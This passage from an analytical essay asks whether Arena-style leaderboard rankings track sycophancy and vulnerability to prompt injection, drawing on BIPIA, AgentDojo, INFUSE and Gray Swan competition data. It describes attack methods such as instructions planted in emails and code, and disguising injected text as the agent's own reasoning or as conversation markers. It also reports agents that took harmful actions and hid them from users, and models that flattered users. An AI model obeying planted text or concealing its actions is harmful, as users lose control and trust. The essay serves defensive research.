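The model's rank would change much less. At about 20 points per standard deviation, a shift of 1.1 standard deviations would gain it about 22 points if its rivals stayed the same, and nothing if they shifted equally. A preference could therefore change every model on a leaderboard a great deal while barely changing the rankings.

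But the calculation probably overstates the shift in practice. HUMAINE's standard deviation describes answers from 51 models, and one model's answers to one prompt surely vary less. If they vary half as much, the shift at β = 0.1 and an odds ratio of 1.12 falls to a quarter, or about 0.3 of HUMAINE's standard deviations. The assumption of a straight line is also doubtful, because people who enjoy a little praise may find a lot of it tiresome. A reward model trained on ordinary answers has few examples of such heavy praise in its training data and could score it wrongly.

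The value β = 0.1 is only illustrative. Its effect depends on the scale of the reward, and developers can stop training early or add signals that counteract the preference. The example shows how a small preference could produce a large shift, but not how large the shift would be in any real model.

### What developers have measured since

When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues later derived. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

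The comparison is with the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI withdrew, so the improvement goes beyond undoing the April mistake. But a model trained to lower a score will usually do well on similar scores, and the system card doesn't explain how much the test's scoring differed from the training signal. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean less praise, since GPT-5-Chat complimented users somewhat more than GPT-4o did in Findeis and colleagues' comparison.

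User feedback continued to favour warmth. In a notice quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 friendlier, with touches such as "Good question", after complaints that it felt too formal. It reported no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests. In October 2025, it released another update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65% to 80% drop in answers that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations, and introduces a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

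Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to examine about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't.

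These rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever gave in to the messages Bhattacharjee and colleagues prepared, but Anthropic studied real conversations, often about disputes in which Claude heard only one side.

To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the ways users push back. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. This removes user approval from the grading but makes the result depend on the grader's judgment. Anthropic still used people's feedback to find real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, then tested whether new models would change course partway through them.

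Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but mentions "wet blanket" replies as an exception, so a developer can evidently overcorrect.

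### Agreeableness and resistance to attack

The GPT-4o episode shows that a model became more agreeable, but it doesn't show that the model became easier to attack. OpenAI hasn't published jailbreak or prompt-injection results for the withdrawn version. OpenAI runs its safety checks before an A/B test, so the April version presumably passed the ones that can block a launch. Those tests focus mostly on harm by malicious users, so a model could pass them while still encouraging an honest user's bad idea.

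If sycophancy and weakness to jailbreaks had a common cause, a large drop in one might come with a drop in the other. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 show no such pattern:

| Test | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks about violence | 95.5% | 94.8% |
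| Safe answers to jailbreaks about abuse, disinformation or hate | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks about sexual content | 96.1% | 96.7% |

Sycophancy fell by almost two-thirds from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, while resistance to known jailbreaks barely changed. The newer model also did worse on tests of whether a user can override an operator's instructions, for example by extracting a secret. This is only weak evidence that the traits are separate, because OpenAI changed many other things between the models and both already resisted most of the jailbreaks.

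Anthropic's models show a similar split. Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and harder to misuse, but slightly more willing to follow a harmful system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes an audit in which another model probed each Claude model in about 3,200 simulated sessions. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested, but when users insisted on something it knew to be wrong, it gave in more often than Sonnet 5 and another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview.

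## The 2023 study that set Arena ratings against prompt injection

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 models from many developers and compared each one's Arena rating with how often it obeyed planted instructions. The higher-rated models tended to obey more often, as you would expect if the Arena rewards exploitable models. The models are long out of date, but the study is still a good example of how hard such a correlation is to interpret.

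### How the test worked

The benchmark, BIPIA, simulates five tasks people give AI assistants: answering questions about emails, web pages and tables, summarizing news articles, and fixing code using answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. The researchers planted a malicious instruction at the start, middle or end of the outside text that the model reads. In one example, the user asks for a summary of a rugby story, and the article contains an instruction to promote a fake antivirus program called AntiV. GPT-4 summarized the story and then advertised AntiV.

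The study used 15 types of attack on the text jobs. Some gave the model an unrelated task, some garbled its answer (by reversing the text, for example), and others had a specific aim such as spreading a scam. The ten types of attack on the code job tried to slip harmful code, such as a program that records keystrokes, into the fix. Combining the texts, instructions and positions gave 86,250 test prompts per model, 91% of them for the text jobs.

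Programs judged whether each attack had succeeded. For many text attacks, a strong language model such as GPT-4 graded the answer. A language detector checked answers to attacks that demanded a translation, and a simple search looked for the malicious snippet in answers about code. That search could have counted some answers as successful attacks when they quoted the snippet only to warn the user about it.

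### The correlation and its two versions

Yi and colleagues took the ratings from Chatbot Arena on 6 November 2023. They first posted the study that year and published a revised version in 2025, with a very different result for GPT-4:

| Model | Arena rating | Attack success, 2023 version | Attack success, 2025 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1,181 | 17% | 31% |
| WizardLM-70B | 1,099 | 8% | 8% |
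| Llama2-Chat-70B | 1,051 | 19% | 19% |

The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. In the 2025 version, the correlation between Arena rating and attack success was 0.64 overall, 0.66 on the text tasks and −0.03 on code. In the 2023 version, the correlations were 0.52, 0.49 and 0.22, respectively.

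With 25 models, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so neither version shows a clear relation on code. Yi and colleagues suggest that the Arena measures general ability and is a poor guide to coding ability. In the 2023 version, OpenAssistant-Pythia-12B, an open model rated only 919, inserted malicious code about as often as GPT-4 did. If the Arena rewarded a general tendency to follow planted text, the code results should show some sign of it too, although the crude snippet search could have missed it.

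### What happens without the two OpenAI models

GPT-4 has an unusually large influence on the overall figure. The formula is

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

where *x* is a model's rating, *y* is its attack success rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. GPT-4's rating is 184 points above average, and its 31% is nearly 19 percentage points above average. Multiplying those two large numbers gives roughly half of the total on the top line, from one model in 25.

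Without GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the correlation among the other 23 models falls from 0.64 to about 0.40. To test whether that could be chance, the standard calculation is

*t* = *r* × √((*n* − 2) / (1 − *r*²)) = 0.40 × √(21 / 0.84) ≈ 2.0

which gives a p-value of about 0.06, just short of the usual threshold of 0.05. The rating now accounts for about 16% of the variation in attack success, down from 41%. On the text tasks alone the correlation falls from 0.66 to 0.44, with a p-value of about 0.04.

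The drop to 0.40 doesn't show that the relation is spurious. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.70, so it includes the published 0.64. Removing the two top-rated models also narrows the range of ratings, which tends to lower a correlation even if the underlying relation is the same.

Much of the headline figure depends on GPT-4's result. Among the other 23 models, attack success is only about two percentage points higher for every 100 additional rating points. A line fitted to those models predicts an attack success rate of about 16% for GPT-4, close to the 17% in the 2023 version and half the 31% in the 2025 version. Updating only the GPT-4 figure in the 2023 table raises the overall correlation by about 0.10, which is most of the increase between the two versions.

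One questionable row lowers the correlation instead. WizardLM-70B and the much smaller WizardLM-13B have almost identical results on all five tasks, including 0.49% and 0.48% on web pages. Two models of such different sizes are unlikely to match this closely, so the researchers may have tested one model twice by mistake. In the 2023 table, dropping the 70B row as well as the two OpenAI models raises the correlation to about 0.51. Dropping the 13B row instead of the 70B row raises it to about 0.46. Both correlations are statistically significant.

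The rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is about 0.52 across all 25 models in the 2023 table. Raising GPT-4 to 31% barely changes it, because GPT-4 was already second highest. But all these p-values wrongly treat the models as independent. The 25 include three sizes of Vicuna and three of Llama 2 Chat, and Vicuna is built on Meta's Llama. The evidence therefore suggests a moderate correlation among the chatbots of 2023, probably weaker than 0.64, though the estimate is very imprecise.

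### Better models as better followers

Yi and colleagues use the Arena rating to measure ability, not to test voters' judgment. They suggest that more capable models understand language better and so follow planted instructions more effectively. On this explanation, the capability confound makes popular models look more vulnerable.

Two other early studies found similar patterns. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, attacked ten models and found a correlation of 0.63 between attack success and model size. They suspected that larger models were more vulnerable because they followed instructions better. *Raccoon* (2024) tested how easily an attacker could get a model to reveal an app's hidden instructions. Models that scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge rather than human voters chooses between answers, were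 easier to attack. Like the Arena, AlpacaEval may reward an appealing manner as well as ability.

Later results were mixed. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a weak relation in the opposite direction (−0.28), with attacks tending to succeed less often on models that scored higher on a knowledge test. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that larger open models still tended to be easier to hijack when ranking documents.

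### Weak models that fail at the attacker's task

Even if weak and strong models obey equally often, the strong ones can have a higher attack success rate because they are better at completing what the attacker wants:

attack success = chance of obeying × chance of completing the task after obeying

Suppose a weak model tries to follow 50% of planted instructions but completes only 40% of those. Its attack success rate is 20%. A stronger model that tries to follow 40% and completes 90% of those has a rate of 36%. The stronger model looks much more vulnerable, although it tries to follow planted instructions less often.

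In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave ten AI agents 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat systems. They planted instructions in the data that the agents' tools returned, such as instructions to transfer money or forward a security code. Agents that completed more tasks without an attack were generally easier to attack, and the correlation in the published figures is about 0.73. Debenedetti and colleagues call this "potentially unsurprising", since weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection works.

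| Agent's model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command-R+ | 25% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 34% |

The explanation fits Command-R+ well, since an agent that fails at three-quarters of its user's tasks will probably fail at many of the attacker's. But attacks on GPT-4o succeeded four times as often as attacks on Claude 3 Opus, though the two models were about equally able. Competence can't explain that difference, which most likely comes from the models' training.

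BIPIA's attacks were mostly simpler than AgentDojo's, and a model needs little skill to add an advertisement to a summary. But five of the 15 text attack types required harder tasks, such as a substitution cipher, base encoding (rewriting text as a code of letters and digits) or translation into a rare language. A small model from 2023 might well try to follow such an instruction and produce nonsense, which would count as a failed attack. Yi and colleagues found that attacks in this group, and those with a specific malicious aim, succeeded more often than unrelated tasks did, especially against GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo.

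Liu and colleagues measured attack success by whether the model got the attacker's task right. To allow for incompetence, they also measured a "matching rate", which is how often the model's answer under attack matched its answer when they gave it the same task openly. A model that obeys the attacker but is bad at the task will tend to give the same wrong answer both times, so it still scores high. The matching rate correlated with model size at 0.64, almost the same as attack success did. This suggests that larger models were more obedient, and that incompetence wasn't the whole explanation.

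However, GPT-4 could have driven that result too. Liu and colleagues list it at 1.5 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as the next largest model, but OpenAI has never published its size. With only ten models, one value that extreme can largely determine the correlation.

### Why neither explanation implicates the voters

Both explanations predict that Yi and colleagues would have found the same pattern if they had used maths exam scores instead of Arena ratings. Able models would score well on the exam and would also be good at following or completing planted instructions. The votes behind the ratings came from ordinary chats, and presumably very few voters saw a model respond to planted text. The correlation therefore isn't evidence that people prefer models that are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

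The study's result isn't evidence against the idea that voters reward some habit that makes models easier to hijack, either. If they did, attack success would vary with rating even among equally able models. We can't check this with the 25 ratings, because the study also uses them to measure ability.

Training on votes could also make models more vulnerable, even if no voter prefers gullibility, by teaching them to follow instructions from any source. A maths exam rewards following instructions less than votes do, so comparing models with similar exam results but different ratings would help detect this.

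### Controls that could separate the explanations

The simplest control is an independent measure of ability, such as a test with an answer key. Call the rating R, vulnerability V and the independent measure C. The partial correlation estimates how R and V are related after removing what C predicts about each:

(*r*(R,V) − *r*(R,C) × *r*(V,C)) / √((1 − *r*(R,C)²) × (1 − *r*(V,C)²))

The published correlation between ratings and vulnerability, *r*(R,V), is 0.64. If ratings correlate with ability at 0.9 and vulnerability correlates with ability at 0.7, the partial correlation controlling for ability is about 0.03, so ability explains almost all of the relationship. If vulnerability correlates with ability at only 0.5, the partial correlation is about 0.50, and popular models are more vulnerable for some other reason. The published figure is compatible with both cases. Even a clear result would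 need some caution, because an imperfect test of ability leaves part of the confound in place.

Researchers could also compare pairs of models with similar accuracy. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 47% of the time against Qwen-2.5-7B and 27% against Llama-3.1-8B, although the two were about equally accurate on the same tasks without an attack. With many such pairs, researchers could check whether the model with the higher Arena score is usually easier to hijack.

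A better measure of vulnerability would also help. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, based on how well a model distinguishes its instructions from the data it is working on. As *ASIDE* (2025) describes the procedure, the tester places an unrelated instruction, called a probe, either among the model's instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the probe when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. A model too weak to carry out the probe at all gets no credit for being safe, which deals with the problem that Debenedetti and colleagues identified.

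Yi and colleagues' test of their own defence comes closest to holding ability fixed. They put special markers around outside text and trained two Vicuna models to ignore instructions planted in it. For Vicuna-7B, attack success fell from 12.4% to 0.5%, while its score on MT-Bench, a general chat test marked out of ten by an AI judge, stayed about the same. Vicuna-13B lost 0.7 points on MT-Bench. The test attacks were of different types from the training attacks, but nobody designed them to defeat this defence, so 0.5% is probably too optimistic. Still, the defence removed most of the smaller model's vulnerability without making it noticeably worse at chatting.

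That defence could also be used to test voters' taste directly. Researchers could enter the original and retrained Vicuna-7B in blind battles on ordinary prompts. If voters favoured the original, that would mean they like something that goes with obeying planted text. To test how training on Arena votes affects a model, researchers could run BIPIA on two copies of it, one trained on those votes and the other on experts' judgments of which answer in each pair was more accurate.

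## Prompt injection tests of 2025 and 2026 set against rank

By 2025, developers were selling agents that read email, browse the web and edit code, so planted instructions could do more harm than they could with the chatbots of 2023. Tests had improved too. BIPIA used a fixed list of attacks, but in the newer tests people invent attacks and adjust them until one works. Gray Swan, a security company, has run two large public competitions of this kind, and the second tested many models that are also ranked on the Arena.

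### Two public competitions

In the first competition, in 2025, anyone could attack about 50 agents, such as shopping assistants and support bots, built on models from ten developers. Each agent had rules it was never supposed to break, for example about leaking company data or giving discounts. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports more than 2 million attempts in a month and 60,000 violations, or about 3% of attempts. Participants got every agent to violate its rules. Attacks that worked on one model worked on others 15% to 50% of the time.

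The second competition focused on planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models over three weeks and succeeded 8,648 times. The organizers wrote 41 scenarios, each with an agent partway through a job for a user. Participants controlled one piece of material the agent was about to read, such as an email or a code comment, and knew which harmful action to aim for. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user misses it.

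In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of manipulation. A program checked for the action, and a language model then checked the message.

Votes are likely to favour models that ignore planted text only if users notice when a model obeys it, and a user who gets an ordinary-looking summary sees no sign that it did. Even if Arena visitors tested agents on their real inboxes, a model that fell for attacks like these would lose few votes.

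### Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate of the 13 models, and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, excluding four pilot scenarios.

A version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from around the turn of 2026 ranks Opus 4.5 fifth and Gemini 2.5 Pro tenth out of almost 300 models. Although the two were only five places apart, attacks succeeded 17 times as often on one as on the other.

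Part of that gap comes from the rule about hiding. In scenarios with both checks,

attack success = share of attempts that cause the harmful action × share of those the agent hides

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, so it did both in 8.5% of attempts. Opus 4.5 did both in 0.5% of attempts. It hid the action in about 24% of the cases where it took it, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action roughly eight times as often as Opus 4.5 and was then about twice as likely to hide it.

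Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, and 8.9% of the time when it called tools directly. Without the computer scenarios, it would still have come last, but by much less.

A difference in settings probably doesn't explain the result. The organizers switched off extended reasoning for most models, including Opus 4.5, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their later test on Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off. If reasoning has the same effect on other models, leaving it on made Gemini slightly harder to attack.

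The rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in everyday use, because real attackers rarely see the whole conversation. Also, the 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts.

The organizers had some interest in the outcome. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models did best, while no one from Google co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan sells red-teaming, and its announcement of the results, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. However, participants saw the models under random names, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, so Anthropic couldn't have steered people away from its own models. But a company that helps design a test may find it easier to prepare for.

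### Attack success and ability

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so attacks succeeded slightly less often on models with higher scores, but a correlation this strong would often arise by chance (p = 0.3).

With only 13 models, the true correlation could be very different. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert *r* into a number whose errors follow a bell curve:

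*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)) = −0.32

The standard error of *z* is 1/√(13 − 3), or 0.32, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.94 to 0.30. This converts to a correlation between −0.74 and 0.29. Higher ability could therefore be associated with much better resistance, slightly worse resistance, or no difference.

Ability is also a poor guide to how vulnerable an individual model is to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

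### Attack success and Arena rank

Dziemian and colleagues didn't compare their results with Arena rankings, but a rough comparison is possible because 11 of the 13 models appear on LMArena's board from around the time of the competition. The other two are Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection.

One measure of a model's vulnerability is the number of successful attacks against it in a collection the organizers assembled afterwards. They included at most nine attacks per model in each scenario, so the count reflects how widely attackers succeeded and isn't inflated by one person repeating a trick hundreds of times.

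| Model | Arena place | Successful attacks in the collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 150 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20 | 109 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 163 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 25 | 211 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 41 | 253 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | about 45 | 276 |
| Grok 4 | 51 | 182 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 143 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 124 | 272 |

Qwen3 VL's rank is an estimate. It falls between DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4 on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, and only its order among the eleven models matters here.

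To get the rank correlation, number the models from 1 to 11 by Arena place, then again by successful attacks, starting with the most attacked. Opus 4.5 is 1st and 11th, a difference of 10, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is 2nd and 1st, a difference of 1. The squares of all eleven differences add up to 286, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 286) / (11 × 120) = −0.30

Models higher on the leaderboard tended to account for slightly fewer successful attacks, the opposite of what you would expect if voters mainly rewarded models that are easy to hijack. But the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.8 to 0.4. That excludes the 0.64 that Yi and colleagues found among 2023 models, but still includes a modest tendency for higher-ranked models to be more vulnerable.

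The estimate depends heavily on the two models at the extremes. The correlation is −0.61 without Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.07 without Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 joined the competition partway through, so attackers had less time to beat it, and the correlation without it is −0.20. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 can't process images, so they missed the eight computer scenarios. Dividing each model's count by its number of scenarios to adjust for this gives a correlation of −0.25.

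The eleven models also come from only eight developers, so they provide less information than eleven unrelated models would. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 models, all facing equally determined attackers.

### A second comparison, from INFUSE

The INFUSE benchmark allows a similar comparison with different attacks. Nguyen and colleagues gave 19 models 40 computing jobs, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, and planted instructions in files, settings and program output. The agents worked by typing commands, so a hijacked one could do real damage inside its sealed test environment. An AI judge counted an average of 19.6% of attacks as successful across 26,220 attacks on agents with no added defences. An attack could count as successful even if the user would have noticed it.

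Thirteen of the 19 models appear on LMArena's board in the same or a closely related version, from Gemini 3 Flash in third place to Llama 3.2 3B in 248th. The rank correlation between their Arena place and attack success is about −0.10, with an interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. These models span a far wider range of ability than those in Gray Swan's competition, but there is still no clear relation between rank and attack success.

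GPT-5 shows how a model can satisfy its user while following an attacker's instructions. It followed the planted instructions in 26.3% of attacks, the fourth-highest rate in INFUSE. But it also completed the user's job in 94.3% of the runs under attack, more often than any other model. It often treated the planted instructions as necessary steps in the job. A user who checked only whether a bug was fixed would rate it highly.

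No model openly refused in more than 1% of attacks, so models that resisted mostly did so by continuing with the user's task. Arena voters punish refusals, but this gives developers little reason to weaken resistance to planted instructions, because resisting them seldom involves refusing the user anything.

### Correlations across models and within them

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for traits that correlated with being hijacked. Models with higher knowledge-test scores tended to be hijacked less often, but the correlation was weak (−0.28), and the plot shows only 16 models, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.25. The correlation was stronger, at about 0.50, for the number of steps a model typically took on the same jobs when it wasn't under attack, with models that took more steps being hijacked more often.

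Run length and hijacking had a correlation of about zero across 21,532 runs, after the researchers subtracted each model's averages from its results. This is evidence against the explanation that agents that take more steps are hijacked more often because they read more material and so have more chances to encounter a planted instruction. If that were the reason, a model's longer runs should also be hijacked more often than its shorter ones.

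For example, suppose a thorough model averages 30 steps and attackers hijack it 25% of the time, while a hasty one averages 10 steps and attackers hijack it 10% of the time. Comparing the two makes long runs look dangerous. But if the thorough model's 40-step runs are no riskier than its 20-step runs, some other difference between the models probably explains the gap. The correlation of 0.50 could also be partly luck, since with 15 models its interval runs from about zero to 0.8.

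Any comparison with Arena rank has the same problem. Each model has only one score on the leaderboard, so researchers can't check whether its vulnerability rises and falls with its popularity. They could instead tell one copy of an agent to be warm and agreeable and another to be blunt, then run the same attacks on both. If attacks succeeded more often on the agreeable copy, agreeableness would be a likely cause, because the copies would otherwise be the same.

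The software around the model also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in their simple test program and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 worked again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original program, but a low attack success rate in one tool doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

### Why training matters more than ability

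Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe predict its resistance better than its ability does, and they cite the same conclusion from the 2025 competition. The three Claude models support this, since they range from 5th to 56th place on the Arena but attacks on them succeeded only 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3% of the time. The collection includes 315 and 272 attacks on Amazon's two models, more than on any model from Anthropic or OpenAI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones.

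Ability alone doesn't make a model resistant to prompt injection. A language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of the email it is reading as one long text. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has to learn what to do when an instruction appears in the wrong part. Without that training, even a very able model may recognize that an instruction comes from a web page and still follow it.

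Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which Dziemian and colleagues cite among the available defences. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, then anything in documents or tool outputs. The developer creates examples in which a lower source contradicts a higher one, such as an email containing an instruction to forward the inbox, and rewards the model for ignoring the lower source. The training also needs examples in which the sources agree, or the model may learn to ignore useful instructions.

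Training on votes from ordinary chats does little to teach a model to resist prompt injection, because nearly every instruction in those chats comes from the user. A company could train a model to please voters and separately train it to distrust planted text, or do only the first. Two models with the same Arena score can differ greatly in their resistance to prompt injection for that reason alone.

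SecAlign is the clearest test, because each SecAlign model has an ordinary twin. Nguyen and colleagues compared Meta's SecAlign versions of two Llama models with the originals on the same attacks:

| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, SecAlign version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| Llama 70B | 29.6% | 7.8% |

The larger original model was slightly more vulnerable than the smaller one, but training made far more difference than size. SecAlign is a form of preference training. It trains the model on pairs of answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted instruction, to prefer the first. Preference training therefore doesn't have to make a model follow anything that looks like an instruction, because the result depends on which answers the developer marks as better.

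The protection weakens against attackers who keep adapting. The collection from Gray Swan's competition has 217 attacks against SecAlign-70B, more than against GPT-5 or Grok 4, even though the computer scenarios did not include SecAlign-70B.

A model's developer is also only a rough guide to how it was trained. In INFUSE, attack success on OpenAI's models ranged from 8.4% for GPT-5 Nano to 33.8% for GPT-4o mini, which covers most of the range for all 19 models. GPT-5 was among the more vulnerable models in INFUSE, although it was among the more resistant in the competition. A company can change its training methods between generations, and training that protects against the attacks in one kind of test may not protect against those in another.

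Google made a large improvement in one generation. When Dziemian and colleagues reran all 2,679 attacks in their collection, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because 344 of the attacks were included because they had already worked on it. But even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the others also succeeded, which is more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's overall rate. Gemini 3 Pro also ranked first on LMArena's leaderboard, so the more popular of the two Google models was also more resistant to these attacks.

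### Disguise and emotional appeals

Dziemian and colleagues had language models sort the attack attempts in the competition into 27 strategies. Planted text that imitated the agent's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. Text that imitated the markers between parts of a conversation succeeded 4.0% of the time and was among the most successful strategies against GPT and Claude models. Both strategies disguise the source of an instruction, which is a natural way to attack a model that has learned to rank instructions by source.

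Emotional appeals had the lowest success rate, at 1.6%. If models followed planted instructions mostly because of a general tendency to please, you would expect a friendly or desperate tone to work better. This is weak evidence, though, because participants chose which strategies to use on which models, and few tried emotional appeals.

Offers of reward and threats of punishment, which also seem to target approval-seeking, succeeded 4.0% of the time. But participants combined about four strategies in the average attempt, so it is hard to tell which ones made an attack succeed.

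### The price of resistance

An operator can make attacks on a model less likely to succeed without retraining it. On a set of jobs where agents were especially vulnerable, Nguyen and colleagues told five models to follow only the original task and repeated the reminder after every step. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The same model, with the same Arena score, can therefore be several times safer in one product than in another.

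These defences can make a model somewhat less useful. With the reminders, the share of users' jobs that Gemma 3 12B completed fell by 17 percentage points, although the share for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose by 42 points, presumably because the attacks no longer interfered with its work.

A model that resists prompt injection may also leave out text that the user wanted. *SecFid* measures security and fidelity in 48 combinations of models and defences. Security is the share of cases in which the model doesn't carry out an instruction in its material, and fidelity is the share in which it keeps the content it should.

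| Model | Security | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 54.5% | 89.9% |

Votes could plausibly favour easily hijacked models even if no voter likes gullibility. Someone who asks for a translation of an email wants all of it, including any sentence that is a command. If one model drops that sentence and the other keeps it, the voter will reasonably prefer the model that keeps it. The effect on the Arena is probably small, because few conversations there involve documents with instructions in them. Opus 4.6 also ranks high on the Arena despite its low fidelity in this test.

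### The Arena team's own attack game

LMSYS, the group behind the Arena, once collected votes and attacks at the same time. In September 2024 it launched *RedTeam Arena*, a website where visitors played a game called Bad Words, trying to get a model to say a forbidden word. The game tested jailbreaks, not planted instructions, because players prompted the model directly.

The scoring is close to the Arena's own. Each round is a contest between a player on one side and a model with a particular prompt on the other. If the player's skill is *s*, the model's resistance is *m* and the prompt's difficulty is *q*, then

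P(player wins) = e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^(*m* + *q*))

When *s* equals *m* + *q*, the player has an even chance. Fitting all three numbers together separates a model's resistance from the skill of the people who attacked it. Gray Swan's raw success rates aren't adjusted for attackers' skill, so a model that attracted unusually good attackers would look weaker than it is. With enough rounds, researchers could compare each model's *m* with its Arena score, although resistance to saying a rude word is a poor predictor of resistance to serious misuse.

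LMSYS wrote that easily persuaded models "are not worse" but more controllable, and that this can be good or bad depending on the use. That is a fair view of a game in which the user wants the model to say a rude word and nobody else suffers. It doesn't apply to planted instructions, because a stranger gains control and the user is harmed.

### Figures for newer models

The models in Gray Swan's competition are no longer near the top of Arena's leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, Opus 4.5 was 54th and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 95th. Developers publish some test results for newer models in their system cards, but the figures aren't on a common scale.

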